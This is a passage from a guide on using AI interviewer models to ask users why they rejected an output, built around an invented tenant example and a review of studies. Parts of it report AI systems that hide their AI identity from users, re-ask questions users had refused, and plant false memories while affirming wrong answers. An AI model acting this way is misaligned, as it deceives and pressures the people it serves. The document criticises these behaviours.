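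If the developer asks immediately, the user still remembers the output and has it on the screen, but is also in the middle of a task. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested how programmers react to such interruptions. For five days, 15 professionals used an assistant that offered suggestions about their code at three different moments.

| When the offer appeared | Offers | Accepted | Dismissed |
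|---|---|---|---|
| After the user wrote an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the user declined the AI's edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After the user saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | Not reported in the text |

The moment after a rejection, when a follow-up dialogue would normally begin, was the worst of the three for making an offer. One participant said the offers felt "like advertisement". Timing may not fully explain the result, because the assistant offered alternatives after a declined edit but a review after a save, and people may have preferred reviews. The numbers are also small, with 12 acceptances from 39 offers (31%).

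These were also offers of help, whereas an interviewer model asks the user to do some work, often for somebody else's benefit. I'd therefore treat 31% as optimistic for a follow-up dialogue. The figure comes from study volunteers who already used AI tools regularly.

Waiting to ask also has drawbacks, because the tenant may forget which draft was too soft or may not come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that people who gave Meta's chatbot more thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of returning. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a survey sent a week later would miss some of the people with the most to complain about.

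Kuo and colleagues compromised in their own daily surveys, which appeared five minutes after someone had used the feature and at most once per session. A natural pause, such as saving finished work, seems a sensible time to ask a programmer. The tenant's situation is different because they still have to write the email after rejecting the draft. If the interviewer model can use the answer to improve the draft, asking immediately helps the tenant with that task. It is better to wait before asking about anything the tenant can't know yet, such as whether the landlord replied.

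### Asking everyone or a random sample

The SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, and programmers object or interrupt after half of them. A developer who asked why every time would put roughly six questions to a programmer per session, which few people would tolerate for long.

A random sample is usually enough to find the common causes. If 40% of rejected landlord emails have the wrong tone, a developer's estimate based on 200 answers from a truly random sample would normally fall within about 7 percentage points of the real figure. Narrowing that to 3.4 points would take 800 answers. Either sample would be large enough to show that tone is a more common problem than length, which accounts for 10%.

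A fault that causes one rejection in 500 probably won't turn up in 200 answers. If the developer can guess where such faults occur, for example in emails that mention legal action, it makes sense to ask about those emails more often. The developer then has to give those answers less weight when estimating how common a cause is. If a type of email is sampled at five times the usual rate, each answer about it should count a fifth as much.

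Heavy users need a limit on how often they are asked, or one programmer who objects a hundred times could dominate the results. A few users who showed no sign of dissatisfaction are also worth asking, because this is the only way to hear directly from people who got a bad output but didn't show it.

### When the people who answer are different

Choosing people at random doesn't help if the ones who reply differ from the ones who don't. Statisticians call the resulting error *nonresponse bias*. Suppose 1,000 tenants reject the landlord email for the reasons given earlier, and the developer asks all of them why. Those whose draft demanded a rent reduction are annoyed, and 30% of them answer. The others care less, and only 5% answer.

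| Cause of the rejection | Tenants | Answers | Share of all rejections | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tone is too soft | 400 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| The date is missing | 300 | 15 | 30% | 15% |
| The draft asks for a rent reduction | 200 | 60 | 20% | 60% |
| The draft is too long | 100 | 5 | 10% | 5% |

The developer receives 100 honest answers and concludes that the rent reduction is the main problem, though it causes only a fifth of the rejections. Asking ten times as many tenants would bring in 1,000 answers, but 60% of them would still be about rent, so the developer would only become more confident in the wrong figure.

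It may still make sense to fix the rent reduction fault first, since people angry enough to answer may have suffered the worst failure. But that is a judgment about how bad the fault is, and the answers don't measure how common it is.

The gap can be just as wide in real systems. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system where user feedback suggested that 34% of answers were good. Correcting for who had responded raised the estimate to 83%. Some types of interaction were more than 28 times as likely as others to attract feedback.

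If the developer in the example knew the response rates, they could easily correct for them. Dividing 60 answers by 0.30 gives 200 tenants, and dividing 20 by 0.05 gives 400. But these rates depend on the reason for the rejection, which the developer learns only from people who answer. The developer can see whether someone clicked thumbs-down, reworded the request or left, and how often each of those groups replies. Weighting by group helps to the extent that the people in a group who didn't reply resemble those who did.

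Simulated users are a poor substitute for dissatisfied users who say little. When Liu and colleagues compared simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations, the simulated users gave much more positive feedback and volunteered more about themselves.

A better remedy is for the developer to pick 100 tenants at random from the 900 who didn't answer and offer them a shorter question or a small payment. If all 100 replied, about 16 would mention the rent reduction. The first round represents 10% of the tenants and the second represents the other 90%, so the combined estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 16%, or about 20%, which matches the true share. In practice some of the 100 would still ignore the request, and the estimate would be off to the extent that they differ from those who replied. Even so, the developer would learn more about the common causes from a hundred paid answers from reluctant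 tenants than from another thousand from annoyed ones.

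## How to run the follow-up dialogue

A follow-up dialogue turns a user's rejection of an output into a failure record. The interviewer model asks for consent, reads the request and the rejected output, and asks an open question about what went wrong. It then locates the faulty passage, distinguishes what the user saw go wrong from what they wanted, and asks one or two further questions. Finally, it checks its understanding against a contrasting case and gives the user a summary to correct. The dialogue ends there, and the record can be written without further input from the user.

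This invented transcript goes through the steps with the tenant who rejected the boiler email.

| Step | Interviewer model | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | "I'm an AI model. May I ask what was wrong with this draft? It takes about two minutes, and you can stop at any time. I'll use your answers to rewrite the email. The company will also keep them for a year to improve the product, unless you say no." | "Fine." |
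| Open question | "What was wrong with the draft?" | "He'll just ignore this." |
| Passage | "Which part makes you think so? You can highlight it, or tell me if something is missing." | Highlights "whenever is convenient for you" |
| Intent | "What do you need to happen once he has read it?" | "I need the heating back before the weekend." |
| Probe | "Why would he ignore that sentence?" | "It's far too polite. He ignored me last time too." |
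| Contrasting case | "If this were your first message about the boiler, would you have sent the draft as it was?" | "Probably, yes." |
| Summary | "You need the heating back before the weekend, and the draft is too polite for a landlord who ignored your last email. What should I correct or add?" | "It was a letter, on 3 November. Say that I'll call the council if nobody comes by Friday." |
| Stop | "Thank you. Here is a new draft." | |

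Six questions is a lot for a tenant with no heating, so the interviewer model should skip any that the tenant has already answered. A tenant who began with "Far too polite, he ignored my last letter and I need heat by the weekend" might have to answer only the last two.

### Consent and storage

The opening message lets users refuse storage, though a developer may prefer to leave consent to the product's general terms because every extra sentence gives the user another reason to close the window. An explanation can reveal much more about a person than a click does. The tenant has just described a dispute with a landlord and a threat to call the council, and may want a better email without wanting a company to keep the story.

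The terms for Anthropic Interviewer, the tool used for the 80,508 interviews mentioned earlier, illustrate what a notice may have to cover. Before participants agree to take part, Anthropic tells them how it plans to use their responses. For sessions in December 2025, it said it would use the responses to do research, publish results and improve its models, and would store the interviews for up to five years. Employees who read the responses would not see the participant's user ID. Claude could consult its memory of a participant's earlier conversations if that feature was on, but would not add the interview to that memory.

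Under the broader terms for sessions from 23 March 2026, Anthropic may share responses with outside researchers or journalists and publish them in de-identified form, subject to choices the participant makes during the session. It may also combine responses with aggregated summaries of the participant's use of Claude and compare one person's answers across several studies. In a supplementary policy, Anthropic lists model training among the uses and refers to its general privacy policy for the storage period.

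Someone who agreed to the terms in December did not agree to let a journalist read their answers. A developer whose terms change in this way needs to know which version each user accepted, and the simplest place to store this is in the failure record.

Some designers hide the fact that a model is asking the questions. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) describes a feedback tool for phone apps that asks follow-up questions. The tool's instructions tell the language model that users don't know they are talking to one, because people may react badly to an AI system. Hiding the model may make the exchange smoother, but users can't give informed consent to an interview if they don't know what is conducting it. Participants in the trial also wanted to know whether their feedback would be anonymous.

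### What the interviewer model reads, and which model to use

FeedAIde collects a screenshot, details of the phone and a log of the user's recent actions before it asks anything. Participants liked not having to explain their whole situation. But Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues point out that too much context can slow the model down, obscure the relevant details and expose private data unnecessarily. The tenant's interviewer needs the request, the draft and the messages about the boiler, but not last month's conversation about a medical test.

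The target model can conduct the interview itself, since it already has the conversation and can use the answers directly in its next draft. But a model trained to help may start helping too soon. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4o to interview people about software they wanted. At first it behaved like an assistant and kept requesting input instead of leading the interview. After the researchers told it to ask more actively, it sometimes asked several questions at once, so they limited it to one at a time, or two on the same topic. A target model with similar habits might apologize to the tenant and write a shorter email before learning that length was not the problem.

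Using one separate interviewer model for all target models also makes their failure records easier to compare. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) used simulations to study how models' preferences about what to ask affect the information they collect. If two target models each interviewed their own users, one might seem to have more problems with tone only because it asked about tone more often. A developer comparing models should therefore have a third model conduct the interviews, then pass the answers to the target model for the rewrite.

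The interviewer model's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that different instructions can dramatically change how an interviewer model behaves. A developer who changes the instructions partway through data collection should treat the records from before and after the change as separate sets.

### Open or closed questions

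An open question lets the tenant name any fault, while a closed one, such as "Was it the tone?", takes one word to answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* that open questions bring in more information but take more thought to answer.

The *expected information gain* of a question puts a number on this. It is the uncertainty before the question minus the expected uncertainty after it:

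expected gain = uncertainty before − sum of (probability of each answer × uncertainty after that answer)

In the landlord example, the uncertainty about the cause starts at 1.85 bits. The tenant answers "yes" to the tone question with probability 0.4, which identifies tone as the cause and leaves no uncertainty. A "no" has probability 0.6 and leaves three causes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, or 1.46 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after the question is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, a gain of 0.97 bits. Asking the tenant to choose between two drafts that differ only in tone would gain the same amount, but someone would have to write the second draft.

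An open question yields 1.85 bits if the tenant answers clearly. If half the tenants type something like "it's just bad", the average gain falls to 0.5 × 1.85 = 0.92 bits, slightly less than the tone question yields. The two questions yield the same amount when about 53% of answers to the open question are clear.

The interviewer model can also ask both questions, using the second only when the first leaves doubt. With half the open answers unclear, the total gain is 1.41 bits in either order. However, a second question is needed in 50% of dialogues when the open question comes first, compared with 60% when the tone question does. The calculation also covers only the four causes in the developer's table. If the draft addressed the landlord by the wrong name, a tenant could mention it in reply to the open question but not to the closed tone question. Both points favour asking the open question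 first and the closed one only if doubt remains.

Choosing the most informative question each time doesn't always give the shortest dialogue. "Was the problem how it was written, or what it said?" separates tone and length from the date and the rent reduction. Each pair has a probability of 0.5, so the answer gives one bit of information. But starting with this question means it always takes two questions to find the cause, whereas asking about tone, then the date, then the rent reduction takes 1.9 on average.

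The interviewer model needs probabilities to do any of this. *VISTA* (2026), a method that asks people survey questions to learn their values, estimates these probabilities from earlier respondents' answers. It also counts only information that helps predict the answers of interest, not everything a question reveals about the person. A developer can similarly count only information that helps choose a repair. If one change to the model's instructions would fix both tone and length, the interviewer doesn't need to ask which of them annoyed the tenant.

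Suggested answers are a compromise between the two kinds of question. FeedAIde offers up to three guesses at what the user wants to report, and the user can tap one or write something else. In the trial with seven gym employees, the guesses matched what people had in mind only about 30% of the time, though participants were delighted when they did. Wrong guesses do little harm if users ignore them, but a hurried tenant may tap the closest one, so it is safer to show suggestions only after the open question has produced an unclear answer.

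### Generative active task elicitation

The most detailed comparison of question types comes from Li and colleagues, whose model, as described earlier, questions people and then predicts their decisions. They call this *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), and they tried three kinds of question:

- **Examples to judge.** The model invents a case and asks for a verdict, such as whether the person would read an article on fusion cuisine.
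- **Yes-or-no questions.** The model asks about a general preference, such as whether the person enjoys articles on health.
- **Open questions.** The model asks, for instance, what hobbies the person has and why they enjoy them.

The study had three tasks. In one, the model predicted which of 16 articles a person would want to read. In another, it predicted whether the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations. In the last, it predicted which of 54 strings of text the person would accept as valid email addresses.

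Each of the 388 participants used one method on one task for up to five minutes. Some answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which served as a prompt. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which the researchers picked either at random or for variety. Each method was scored on the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose, and methods that raised this probability early scored higher.

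Open questions did significantly better than user-written prompts in the article and email address tasks, and about as well in the moral task. They also did better than both sets of labelled examples. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in all three tasks, although the difference in the moral task could have been due to chance. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt.

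The email result is less impressive than it seems, because the written prompts in that task made the model's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. Open questions also fell behind on the emails when the researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o. After the full five minutes, many of the differences were no longer statistically significant, which suggests that GATE mainly learned faster. That may be the more useful advantage in a follow-up dialogue, since few tenants would answer questions for five minutes.

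GATE collects preferences before any output exists, so its participants had to imagine what they might like, while the tenant has a draft to point at. The participants were also paid volunteers, and none had just received a bad email. The results are a good reason to ask users questions instead of waiting for them to write everything down, but they don't show which type of question works best after a user rejects an output.

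Later work has mostly tried to improve how the model chooses its questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to ask for more information when a task is ambiguous. *TO-GATE* (2025) adds training that penalizes ineffective questions and a component that summarizes the answers. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects questions based on expected information gain, and produced better film recommendations than a model with ordinary instructions. The last two papers tested their methods on simulated users, so the results don't show whether real users would tire of the questions.

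### From the symptom to the cause

The tenant's comment "He'll just ignore this" describes a symptom and could apply to any sentence in the draft. Asking the tenant to highlight a passage narrows it down with little effort. The question should also let the user say that something is missing, because missing content can't be highlighted. Without that option, a tenant who wanted the draft to include the date of the earlier complaint might mark a harmless sentence just to move on.

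The interviewer model then asks about the tenant's intent, and the wording matters. Asking "What should the email say?" means asking the tenant for a solution. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) lists this as a common interviewer mistake, along with using jargon, asking questions that are too long or vague, and failing to pursue an unclear or contradictory remark. The list comes from research on software interviews.

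In FeedAIde's trial, two experts who assessed its reports noted that its questions often refined the feature a user had asked for instead of uncovering the problem behind it. One of them, a designer, said that users themselves commonly focus on solutions rather than problems, and that finding the solution is the designer's job. A tenant who says "make it shorter" needs to be asked what the email has to achieve, not how many words it should have.

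The record should still include the tenant's wishes for the new draft. Asking for them at the end, as in the transcript, lets the developer learn the intent first and then compare the wishes with it.

A probe should pick up the user's own words. "Why would he ignore that sentence?" brings out both the tone and the earlier complaint, though the question mentions neither. One or two probes are usually enough, because each further question takes more of the user's time and tends to reveal less. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's follow-up questions were better than people's when the instructions warned against a particular mistake, so a developer may as well include the list of mistakes in the interviewer model's instructions.

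### The contrasting case

The interviewer model should test its understanding on at least one concrete case, because people can describe a rule and then break it when they see an example. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu. Longer questioning doesn't necessarily help. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that, after an hour of questions, a model predicted people's decisions in moral dilemmas no better than guessing the majority answer would.

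The case in the transcript uses the same draft in different circumstances. The tenant answers that they would probably have sent the polite version as a first message, so it looks more useful to have the model check for earlier complaints before it chooses a tone. A developer who had only the comment "far too polite" might have made every complaint email firmer, including those from tenants whose landlords have done nothing wrong yet.

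The interviewer model could also keep the circumstances the same and change the draft, by showing a firmer version of the highlighted sentence. This works better when it is unclear which feature caused the rejection, and it lets the tenant judge a real sentence instead of an imagined situation. Changing the circumstances works better when the cause seems clear but the developer doesn't know how widely it applies. If there is time for only one, the choice depends on which doubt is greater.

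### The summary, the stop and the record

Shen and colleagues also list ending an interview without a summary as a common mistake. The summary in the transcript mistakenly refers to the tenant's letter as an email. Asking "What should I correct or add?" makes it easy for the tenant to correct this. "Is that right?" would have been quicker, but an impatient tenant could have just said yes, leaving the error in the record and the date of the letter unmentioned.

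The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. FeedAIde always asks two, so users know what to expect. But two is more than needed when a user's first message explains the whole problem, and it isn't enough when the user has only typed "bad".

*VISTA* has a more flexible rule, which ends the dialogue when the best remaining question would gain less than a set fraction of the information the best question would have gained at the start. Suppose the fraction is a quarter and the interviewer model can ask about only one cause at a time. The best question at the start is about tone and would gain 0.97 bits, so the dialogue ends when no question would gain more than 0.24. If the tenant's first answer makes tone 90% likely to be the cause, confirming it would still gain 0.47 bits, so the model should ask. If the answer makes tone 97% likely, confirming it would gain only 0.19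 bits, so the model should stop looking for the cause.

A flexible stopping rule still needs a maximum length, because the calculation doesn't account for the tenant's patience. The dialogue should also end if the tenant refuses to answer or asks to stop, regardless of the calculation.

The tenant's dialogue produces this failure record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | An email to the landlord about a broken boiler |
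| Output | The full draft, with "whenever is convenient for you" marked |
| Symptom | "He'll just ignore this." |
| Intent | "I need the heating back before the weekend." |
| Presumed cause | "It's far too polite." The landlord ignored a letter of 3 November. |
| Wanted output | "Say that I'll call the council if nobody comes by Friday." |
| Contrasting case | Would probably have sent the draft as a first message |
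| Model's interpretation | Check for earlier complaints before choosing a tone |
| Consent | Agreed to the rewrite and to storage for one year, under the current terms |

The first six fields are the ones defined earlier, and the other three help a developer decide how to use them. The record keeps the tenant's words wherever possible and puts the model's interpretation in a separate field, so nobody mistakes it for something the tenant said. FeedAIde makes a similar distinction by writing one summary of what the user meant and another for developers. It also saves every question and answer, so a developer can check whether a question was leading.

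The cause remains "presumed" because people can sincerely give a reason that did not drive their choice, an error called *confabulation*. If the tenant leaves halfway through, the model should leave the remaining fields blank rather than guess. A record with only a request, an output and a symptom is still more useful than a thumbs-down.

### How dialogues go wrong

Huang and colleagues provide a useful catalogue of failures. They studied customer-service chatbots that answer finance questions while trying to collect market information for the company. They had GPT-5 diagnose what went wrong in each of the 100 dialogues with the lowest satisfaction scores, then grouped the results. The tenant examples are invented.

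| What went wrong | Share | How it might look with the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot missed a key fact or what the user wanted | 44% | It asks how large the rent reduction should be, though the tenant wants a repair |
| It stuck to its planned questions | 25% | It asks about length after the tenant has complained about the tone |
| It repeated a question after a refusal | 17% | It asks for a highlighted passage again after "I'm not going through it line by line" |
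| It could not follow or steer a change of subject | 14% | The tenant asks about the law on heating, and it never gets back to the draft |

The shares are only a rough guide. The researchers relied mainly on simulated users, and they calculated satisfaction from how well the questions fitted the conversation and how often users rejected them, so dialogues with many refusals were bound to rank among the worst. Still, the largest group is failures to understand what the user had already said, which better timing would not fix.

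In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks how much of its cash flow a company retained in 2013. The chatbot answers, then asks about tax deductions between 2014 and 2016. The user declines and changes the subject, and the chatbot asks the same question again. To discourage this, they trained a small separate model to decide when to ask. It earned 2 points for obtaining the information, lost 1 for a refusal, and earned 1.5 for not asking again right after a refusal.

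The chatbot also lost 2 points for staying passive too long, which encouraged it to try again later. In a dialogue that the researchers present as a success, it returns to its question three turns after a refusal and gets the answer. A company collecting market data may find that acceptable, but the tenant's interviewer should not copy it, because someone who has given in is likely to give a short and careless explanation.

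A model can also get stuck on a topic without any refusal. When Li and colleagues tried GATE with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether running could build resilience in real emergencies. In early trials with free conversation, GPT-4 also repeated itself or lost track of the task after a distracting reply. Restricting it to one type of question helped, which supports giving an interviewer model a fixed sequence of steps.

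Leading questions are harder to spot because the dialogue seems to go well. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested deliberately misleading questions in interviews with witnesses to a crime. The questions produced false memories in 36.4% of responses when a generative chatbot asked them, 26.8% when a scripted chatbot did, and 21.6% in a written survey. The generative chatbot also told people that their wrong answers were correct, which probably strengthened the effect.

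An interviewer model that isn't trying to mislead should do much less harm than one that is, and the tenant can check any claim about the draft against the screen. But the screen doesn't show how the landlord behaved. The question "Was it too polite, given that he keeps ignoring you?" suggests a cause and also assumes that the landlord has been ignoring the tenant, and a tired tenant may accept both. The interviewer model should wait for the tenant to name a cause before mentioning one, and reply to the answer with "Thank you" instead of "Good point".

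## What interviewer models have obtained from users

No published study appears to include a real dialogue like the tenant's, in which someone is questioned just after rejecting an output from an assistant they use for their own purposes. The nearest evidence comes from paid participants who chatted with a model and from gym staff who reported faults in an app. In other studies, AI interviewers questioned people about different subjects. Together, these studies show that people will answer such questions, often willingly, but provide less evidence on whether the answers are better than those a simple form would have collected.

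### CLUE

CLUE is the closest of these systems to a follow-up dialogue. Liu and colleagues ran it in December 2024 and January 2025 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The system randomly assigned each participant one of six models without naming it, and the participant chatted with it for 10 to 15 minutes about anything they liked. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. An interviewer model, also GPT-4o, then read the chat and asked the participant about it.

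The interviewer was instructed to ask five to ten questions, one at a time, on six topics: whether the model had understood the request, whether it had met the user's needs, whether its information was credible, the user's general opinion, suggested improvements, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The interviewer could ask up to two follow-up questions on any answer, a limit the researchers added because an earlier version sometimes probed too much.

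Another model filtered the 1,989 collected sessions down to 1,206, removing incomplete sessions, answers that made no sense, and participants who had a chatbot do the task for them. People paid by the task have a reason to use a chatbot that users with a real problem, such as a tenant with no heating, do not. In a check of 120 sessions, 91% of those the filter rejected were poor, but it caught only 72% of the poor ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 280 of the 1,206 remaining sessions, nearly a quarter, are poor. Participants earned $4 to $6 each, so each session kept cost roughly $7 to $10, including payments for the discarded ones.

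Human annotators then found that the interviewer had covered 74% of its planned topics on average. It asked for a general opinion in 90% of interviews but asked about credibility in only 37%, which is worrying because users may not mention doubtful facts unless asked. It asked follow-up questions in more than half of the interviews, 1.3 on average.

The interviews lasted about eight minutes, and participants wrote 88 words over about nine exchanges. The average reply was between nine and ten words, about as long as the tenant's "It's far too polite. He ignored me last time too."

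A separate analysis model sorted each exchange by topic, scored the reply from 1 to 3, and extracted specific points, which the researchers grouped into themes. Before extracting points, the model dropped very short replies, generic ones such as "I don't know", and those that amounted to yes or no. Only about 27% of the replies passed this filter. The instructions give "yes it was fast" as an example of a reply with nothing worth extracting, though a developer working on speed might find it useful.

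The surviving replies included requests that ratings could not have conveyed. Participants wanted shorter answers ("the bot talks too much"), images, current information from the internet, and responses better tailored to the person asking. Some liked seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while others wanted to be able to turn the display off.

The follow-up questions also elicited criticism from people who were nearly satisfied. When one participant gave a rating of 4.5, the interviewer asked what would have made it a 5, and the participant wanted the responses to be "a bit less robotic". This is a modest result, but a developer who saw only the 4.5 would have had no reason to look for a problem.

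Most of these, though, are feature requests about the whole session. A developer who reads "the bot talks too much" still doesn't know which reply was too long or what the user would have cut.

### Two scores for the same chats

CLUE also collected both comments and numerical satisfaction ratings from the same people. The analysis model scored the comments from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). To make the two scales comparable, the last column below shows where each average falls between the bottom and top of its scale.

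| Judgment | Average | Scale | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on understanding | 2.60 | 1 to 3 | 80% |
| Comments on credibility | 2.36 | 1 to 3 | 68% |
| Comments on meeting needs | 2.29 | 1 to 3 | 65% |
| Comments giving a general opinion | 1.97 | 1 to 3 | 49% |
| Participants' own rating | 4.58 | 1 to 5 | 90% |

The models look mediocre overall in the comments but excellent in the ratings. Liu and colleagues conclude that people rate leniently but say what they really think in interviews. If so, this would be a strong argument for follow-up dialogues, because a developer who relied on ratings would miss most of the dissatisfaction.

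The models also rank differently on the two measures. The two DeepSeek models had the best scores for general opinion but two of the three lowest ratings from participants, including the lowest of all. Llama had the highest rating and the second-lowest score for general opinion. Many of the gaps between models are small, and the researchers say the scores are too insensitive to separate them.

But the difference between 1.97 and 4.58 could have several other causes, including the coding. The analysis model's instructions called for a number from 1 to 3 without defining the numbers. A comment like "good, but a bit wordy" could easily get a 2 from the model and a 4 from the person who wrote it. The "general opinion" category was also the least accurate of the six, since 29% of the exchanges the model put there belonged elsewhere. It seems odd that people who thought a model understood them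 well and mostly met their needs would have such a middling opinion of it overall, and a fault in that category would explain it.

The scales may account for part of the gap. A three-point scale has only one rating between bad and good, so mild criticism lowers the score by half of the range. On a five-point scale, the same criticism might lower it by a quarter. The gap also depends heavily on which comments one chooses, since comments and ratings differ by 41 percentage points for general opinion but only 10 for understanding.

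Only workers whose past clients had approved at least 99% of their tasks could take part, and workers protecting such a record may hesitate to give a low score to the people about to approve their work. The interviewer may also have encouraged high ratings. In the published sample interview, it replied "I'm glad to hear that!" to praise before asking for the rating.

A fairer test would be to show independent readers each participant's comments without the rating and ask them to guess the rating on the same five-point scale. If their guesses averaged 3, the comments would be harsher than the ratings. Until then, CLUE's result is a good reason to suspect that ratings overstate how highly users think of a model, but the size of the gap means little.

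### FeedAIde

Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues more directly compared questions with a plain form. They tested FeedAIde, the tool for reporting faults in phone apps, in an app that a gym's employees use for checklists and other daily tasks. The app had about 20 active users and already included a text box for feedback. It had received two reports in more than a year.

Seven employees reported the same four problems with both tools, in varying order. Two were bugs that the researchers put back into the app, including a crash when the user tried to phone the concierge. The other two were feature requests that the researchers described to the participants. FeedAIde recorded the context automatically, then offered guesses at the complaint and asked two questions.

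All seven participants preferred FeedAIde to the text box. They rated its ease of use at 3.71 out of 4, compared with 2.86 for the text box, and its helpfulness at 3.43, compared with 1.14. One said that having to write so much in the text box made them angry. Their main complaint about FeedAIde was the 10 to 20 second wait for each response. These ratings may be too high, since a researcher sat beside each participant during the test.

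The sessions produced 54 usable reports. An app developer and a specialist in user experience, working separately, assessed all of them.

| Experts' assessment | Text box | FeedAIde |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports: what happened, out of 2 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Bug reports: what should have happened, out of 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bug reports: steps to reproduce the fault, out of 2 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| Feature requests that state the underlying problem | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
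| Feature requests with a correct summary | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

FeedAIde's largest improvement was in steps to reproduce, where it scored full marks because the app logged them automatically. A text box with the same log attached would have done as well. The number of requests that included the underlying problem rose from 0 to 7, which seems to be due more to the questions. One participant wrote "Add attachments to To-Dos" in the text box, while one of the FeedAIde reports made the same request and explained that it would make it easier to share important information. Nearly half of the requests still lacked the underlying problem after two questions.

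The two experts agreed closely, but one was an author of the study, and the two tools' reports look so different that both experts could probably tell them apart. The experts judged how complete the reports were, but nobody measured whether the longer version helped developers fix bugs faster.

### App bugs and AI failures

As noted earlier, people who report a fault in an app or an AI output often don't know which details matter. They may also be hard to reach later. Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues cite research in which about 45% of developers' replies to app reviews asked for more detail. Other research they cite found that many users never answer such questions and the rest often take hours or days. This supports asking while the user is still there and automatically collecting any information the system already has.

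Bug reports and records of AI failures differ most in expected behaviour. Both tools got full marks for it because everyone knows that an app should not crash, so the experts could fill in that part of a bug report themselves. Nobody can tell from the boiler email alone what it should have said to this landlord, so expected behaviour is the part of a failure record that users most need to be asked about.

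A log is also less informative about an AI failure than about a software crash. It can show that an app crashed after the user pressed a certain button, and pressing the button again will usually repeat the crash. The saved conversation shows what the tenant asked for, but it doesn't include the ignored letter, and the same request may produce a different draft next time. Fixing a crash helps everyone who presses the button, while a firmer tone that helps this tenant may harm one who lives in the landlord's house.

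The feature requests in the gym study are therefore a better guide than the bug reports. In both a feature request and a rejected draft, the user wants something the developer can't see, and often names a solution instead of the problem. The feature requests were where FeedAIde's questions helped, and also where they most often fell short.

### Adding a probe to a survey question

Larger experiments have tested follow-up questions about topics other than AI outputs. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, surveyed 1,800 Americans about the country's most important problem, the economy, their sources of news and their jobs. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group answered standard questions. In the second, a model asked for more detail or a more relevant answer, at most once per question. In the third, the model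 categorized each answer and asked the person to confirm the category.

Human coders, who didn't know which group an answer came from, compared the standard answers with those that included a reply to a probe. On questions about the country's problems and the economy, the probed answers were substantially more specific and more likely to include a reason, but no more relevant or complete. The increase in reasons is encouraging for follow-up dialogues, because a thumbs-down doesn't include one.

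The results were less favourable on a second measure, *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which the researchers used to calculate how much the words in each answer differed from the words everyone else used for the same question. Although people said more when probed, probing did not increase this divergence and sometimes reduced it, so they mostly used the same terms as other respondents.

For a developer, this could mean that probes explain known causes of failure better but uncover few new ones. The measure is crude because it counts words and ignores what they mean together. For example, "He ignored my letter" uses only common words, but it would still be new information to someone who thought tone had caused the rejection.

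Surveys took six minutes on average with requests for more detail and three without. In one of the two groups with follow-up questions, 88 people dropped out, about 13% of those who started, compared with 43 people, or 7%, in the group without them. The participants were members of a market research panel who had chosen to take a survey, and users who have just rejected an email would probably leave sooner.

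In the group that confirmed categories, the model categorized each person's reason for their view of the economy and asked whether the category was right. Of these respondents, 96% said yes, while independent coders agreed with only 67% of the same kind of categorization. Respondents know what they meant better than a coder does, so they may sometimes have been right. But they chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to 10 to 40% of answers, so some people evidently accepted a category that was merely close. A tenant asked to confirm a summary such as "So the tone was the problem?" might do the same, which is another reason to end with "What should I correct or add?"

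### AI and human interviewers

A developer could also pay people to interview users. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI interviewers by randomly assigning 41 university students to an AI or to one of two people with some training in interviewing. All the interviews used the same chat window and the same main questions, which were about times the students had needed help with their studies. The students knew whether they were talking to a person.

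| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Median length of the interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Specificity of answers, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, out of 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
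| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer obtained 65% more text per interview, entirely because it asked 2.2 times as many questions. The answers it got were about three quarters as long, though this difference could have been due to chance.

This advantage would disappear in a follow-up dialogue. If a tenant will answer only five questions, the answers would total about 560 characters with the AI interviewer (5 × 112) and 750 with the human one (5 × 150). The AI interviewer's speed would still help, since few tenants would wait 39 seconds for the next question.

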